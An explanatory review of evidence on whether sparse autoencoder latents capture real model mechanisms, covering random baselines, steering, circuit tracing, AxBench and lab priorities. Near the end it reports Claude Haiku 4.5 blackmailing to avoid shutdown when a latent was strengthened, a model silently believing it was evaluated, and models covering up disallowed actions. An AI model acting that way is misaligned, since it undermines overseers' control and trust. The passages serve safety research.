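The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and a summary posted with it called them "barely better than random baselines". The current version concludes more narrowly that the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, much as Heap and colleagues did after their experiments on untrained transformers. It calls this a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

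The evidence supports the narrower claim, at least for probing and auto-interpretability scores. Frozen TopK SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's excellent recovery on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. That may be true, but similar scores can't show that recovery failed if the tests can't detect recovery.

They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train all three frozen versions and report the gap between its score and theirs on each test. A large gap would be better evidence of learning than a high score.

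Other researchers have found such gaps on different tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding items, such as terms in different biomedical vocabularies. It compares the trained SAE with a random encoder that has the same width, 131,072, and about the same average number of active latents. Scores are the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random encoder, which did worse than the raw activations. The random encoder was somewhat handicapped, because 11 percent of its latents never fired in the sample used to set its threshold and half the inputs activated 50 latents or fewer.

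*SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts properties of clinical trials from a language model's activations. SAE latents also did better than random directions there. For one property, sample size, the method for choosing predictors kept 107 SAE latents but 408 random directions, as one would expect if each random direction carries a little information about many things.

Matching and prediction show that trained latents are more useful than random ones, but not that the network uses them. Testing SAEs on a computation researchers already understand comes closer to showing that. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested them on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that mentions one name twice and another once. The correct completion is the name mentioned once. Earlier work had analysed how the model does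 this, so the experimenters could build dictionaries from labelled variables, such as the two names, and compare the SAEs with those dictionaries.

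## Evidence that a latent belongs to the model

For most of what a language model does, nobody has an independent account of the computation to compare an SAE with. Researchers can still change a latent while the model runs and check whether the output changes as its label would suggest. A latent can be readable because of patterns in the text alone, since even random layers preserve which tokens are present. Those patterns alone are much less likely to produce the expected change in output, which also depends on how later layers use the latent's direction.

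### Changing one latent

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used such edits in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of latents from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure. The SAE encodes an activation $x$ and reconstructs it, and the experimenters record the reconstruction error. They then set one latent $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode the edited code and add the error back, so that the SAE's own mistakes don't disturb the model. Everything except the edited latent cancels, which leaves

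$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The model continues from $x_{\text{new}}$. Researchers call this steering.

The edit in the formula only adds a vector. The SAE supplies the direction $d_f$ and the latent's current value, but experimenters could add any other vector in the same way. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the direction is one of the model's own variables. Suppose later layers read a feature along $f$, no later layer reads $r$, and the latent points along $0.6f + 0.8r$. An edit along the latent that is 1.67 times as strong then has exactly the same effect on the output as an edit along $f$. Similarly, a "blue square" latent would pass a test that only checks whether the output becomes bluer.

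When an edit is small, measuring one effect on the output determines only one number about the latent's direction. A direction in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so many different directions would pass the same test. This may partly explain why SAEs held within 37 degrees of random directions edited facts as well as trained SAEs did. Strong edits can also push activations into states that no text would produce, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of "controlled damage".

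An edit with no effect is hard to interpret too, because the model may use the latent only on other prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two latents that both fire on "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. They then checked which later latents each one connects to, and found that the one with no effect connects to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. So they asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing that latent now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

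The second result is only a single case, but it is better evidence than an ordinary successful edit because the researchers used the connections to predict which prompt should be affected, then tested it. Neuroscientists did something similar when they showed mice images that a model predicted would excite particular neurons.

Anthropic also ran a slightly larger test, with 10 groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given examples of where each latent fires, 0.446 when also given the words each latent directly promotes, and 0.355 when given the downstream connections as well.

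For these groups, using when each latent fires to pick the one that mattered was little better than guessing. The researchers had chosen latents that looked alike, so the usual descriptions would probably do better on a random sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

### Tracing a computation

Circuit tracing extends the test from one latent to a chain of them. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method on an 18-layer language model. The method builds a replacement model by swapping the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately, for small sparse networks called transcoders. A transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

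Researchers then run one prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they take on it. What remains is linear, so the contribution of one latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is fixed for that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for models that take both images and text. After removing the small contributions, researchers have a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output.

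A transcoder has to reproduce a step of the model's computation, which is a stricter requirement than reproducing its activations at one point. A replacement model built from transcoders might still reach the right answer through different steps from the original. The graph of how its latents affect one another is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by switching off latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

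Freezing the nonlinear steps causes some errors by itself. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from one source and −2 from another, so its output is 1. The frozen graph predicts that removing the first source will lower the output to −2, but a ReLU unit's output can't go below zero.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators and tests the graphs by switching off one source at a time in the original model. It compares the order of the effects with the order in the graph, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.69 for one generator, 0.64 for a second and 0.57 for a third, so the graphs captured a good part of the computation but were often wrong about which source mattered more. For the third generator, the contributions missed the target latent's activity by a median of 43 percent even before pruning. Much of that comes from targets that were barely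 active, where a small error is a large percentage. Among the 35 of 80 graphs with stronger targets, the median was 26.5 percent.

The method has other known gaps. It originally froze attention, so its graphs can show what information moved between two positions but not why the model attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of reading notes, circuit tracing yields a satisfying explanation for about 25 percent of prompts, and latents that work by preventing an output are especially hard to read. In the vision-language study, human experts derived the final circuit from the graph, which brings back some of the subjective judgement the method is meant to reduce.

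Researchers at five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their labels. If a graph passes tests in the original model, its latents are unlikely to describe information the model carries but never uses. Passing these tests also constrains the latents' directions more than a single edit does, because each latent must have the right effects on several others. But the transcoder's sparsity penalty still influences how the graph divides the computation into steps. A transcoder could merge two variables that usually act together, and the graph would still predict most effects correctly.

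### Comparison with simpler methods

A latent can do well on a task because almost any sensible way of reading the activations would. To check for this, researchers test simpler methods on the same task.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They trained some classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B with five standard methods, and others on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose values differed most between the two answers. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, once from the standard classifiers alone and once from all of them. When data was plentiful and balanced, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including the SAE options slightly lowered the average test score.

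A dictionary of meaningful concepts should help most when the data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs with small training sets, rare positive examples, randomly flipped labels and test data that differed from the training data. On average, SAEs did not improve performance under any of these conditions.

A latent's label can be too broad. One latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French (0.5 is chance), and it didn't fire at all on the French translation of "living room". The latent may well correspond to something the model represents, such as the English phrase, but it doesn't stand for living rooms in general.

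Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak comparison can make SAEs look better. In their main tests, SAE classifiers used only the last token and beat the standard methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE classifiers could use every token but the standard methods were still restricted to the last one. When the standard methods could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

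*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE latents. The detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't. For steering, a language model gave each text three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

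| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation, yet it beat the SAE at both tasks.

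Much of the SAE's trouble with detection came from its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering didn't improve. The linear probe shows the difference between detection and steering even more clearly, because it was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. A direction that accurately detects a concept may therefore be a poor one for adding it.

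We can infer little about whether latents are real from the fact that prompting outperforms them, because a prompt uses everything the model has learned, including how to follow instructions. The difference-in-means result matters more, because if a simple average does better than a latent, success at these tasks can't be evidence that the SAE has divided the activations correctly. Failure isn't strong evidence against the latents either, since, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a model's true variables might give a classifier only a small advantage.

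Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They relabelled latents from Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They removed latents with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting.

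They also found that removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Latents chosen because they fired on posts about a topic also tended to make the model write about that topic. This is encouraging because the matching step doesn't guarantee it.

The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were steered toward simpler ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun the difference in means on these tags either. The 50 latents were also the best matches from a dictionary of 131,000, so their scores don't show how well a typical latent steers.

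### Finding what nobody asked for

Difference in means and linear probes need examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of it. An SAE learns its latents without being told what to look for, an advantage that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can use an SAE to find problems they hadn't suspected.

Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it did not match the labels really were ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, their majority vote contradicted 25 percent of the labels.

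The researchers later found that an ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels picked out the same kind of sentence, but the single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled examples. Another latent led them to notice that AI-written texts in a different dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human-written ones often ended with a space. An ordinary classifier could have revealed this too.

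The SAE prompted both discoveries, though it wasn't strictly necessary for either. Neither depended on the latent being one of the model's own variables, because the researchers confirmed the problem by looking at the data. An SAE with a partly wrong dictionary can still be a good source of hypotheses, as long as researchers test them independently.

### Curve detectors in an image network

Image networks are one of the few places where researchers can compare latents with structure that had already been mapped. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a well-studied family of neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a particular orientation. Researchers had already measured these preferences using synthetic curves of different orientations and radii, and there were gaps in the orientations the neurons covered.

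In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on activations from the same layer and showed the network the same kind of synthetic curves. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between those neurons' orientations.

This is stronger evidence than a readable label. Researchers can predict from the known neurons what a missing member of the family should look like, and testing with synthetic curves rules out a latent that only responds to things that often appear with curves in photographs, such as wheels or faces.

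The SAE could still have created the missing detectors. A curve halfway between the preferred orientations of two neurons should activate both. As with the blue square, a single latent for the joint pattern would have a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones, so the SAE could learn a latent for the intermediate orientation even if later layers use only the two individual neurons. Gorton's experiments don't test whether later layers use the joint pattern as a distinct feature, which would have to be shown to rule this out.

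The penalty clearly affected another latent. One neuron in the same layer responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE divided it into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty, the combined latent became weaker and the other two became stronger. Gorton suspected that the combined latent was a failure of the SAE. That is plausible, but a stronger penalty doesn't always give a truer dictionary. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic survey.

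Nick Cammarata, who helped characterise the curve neurons, now doubts that networks like InceptionV1 need SAEs at all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that InceptionV1's neurons were confusing because of its architecture and weak interpretability tools, not superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged.

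Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. The essay comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls its main claim a working hypothesis.

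If Cammarata is right, much of the uncertainty about dictionaries disappears. A neuron is part of the network whether or not anyone studies it, so its direction can't come from an SAE's penalty or random initialization. The neuron's label could still be wrong, so researchers would have to test that label the same way they test a label for a latent.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responded to Cammarata's essay and related work from Goodfire. That work had found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The response recalls that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A small average loss is weak reassurance about those, because rare inputs hardly affect an average.

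### Models with few connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its computation is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. To find the part of a model that performs a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped severely, so the model did depend on it.

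When a model is trained under a sparsity constraint, sparsity is a property of the model rather than an assumption of the analysis, as it is with an SAE. The connections therefore can't be artifacts of a second network's sparsity penalty. But studying such a model shows little about how ordinary models compute, since they learned without that constraint. The same work therefore trains linear maps, called bridges, between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. Researchers would still need to intervene in the ordinary model to test whether a circuit carries over through a bridge.

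Even a sparse model isn't fully readable. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated test in which a language model writes a short explanation of when a weight matters, and the experimenters check the explanation on new data. In two sparse models, 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) lists Pythia-70M among the ordinary models used as controls.

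The ordinary models are a baseline, as random transformers were for SAEs. They show how often a weight passes without the structure of interest. The sparse models did much better, but most of their nonzero weights still failed.

### How laboratories use these tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. That December, Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by whether its methods solve them.

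Anthropic still uses dictionaries of latents. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 call SAEs "a valuable tool", and the May updates describe using one to investigate a model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognised the test and refused. Several latents seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on that desperation. It was also the only one of them that made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

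The edit shows that this direction can produce blackmail, but not that the same latent would be responsible if a model blackmailed someone without being steered. To establish that, researchers would have to find the latent active in such a case and show that suppressing it prevents the behaviour.

Other tools turn activations into text without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The description replaces the sparse code, so a user reads prose instead of a list of latents.

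A form of the old problem remains, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being true. The two copies could learn wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader, and a fluent language model can add details because they sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so, and independent methods supported this. In another test, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that experimenters had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those using baseline methods. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, because the experimenters knew the right answer.

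Anthropic also developed the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe an improved version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Part of the improvement comes from discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts and filtering out spurious words afterwards.

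According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account of that kind has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

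Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. The team also helps investigate unwanted behaviour afterwards, such as cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, because those investigations often depend on knowing what drove the model's decisions.
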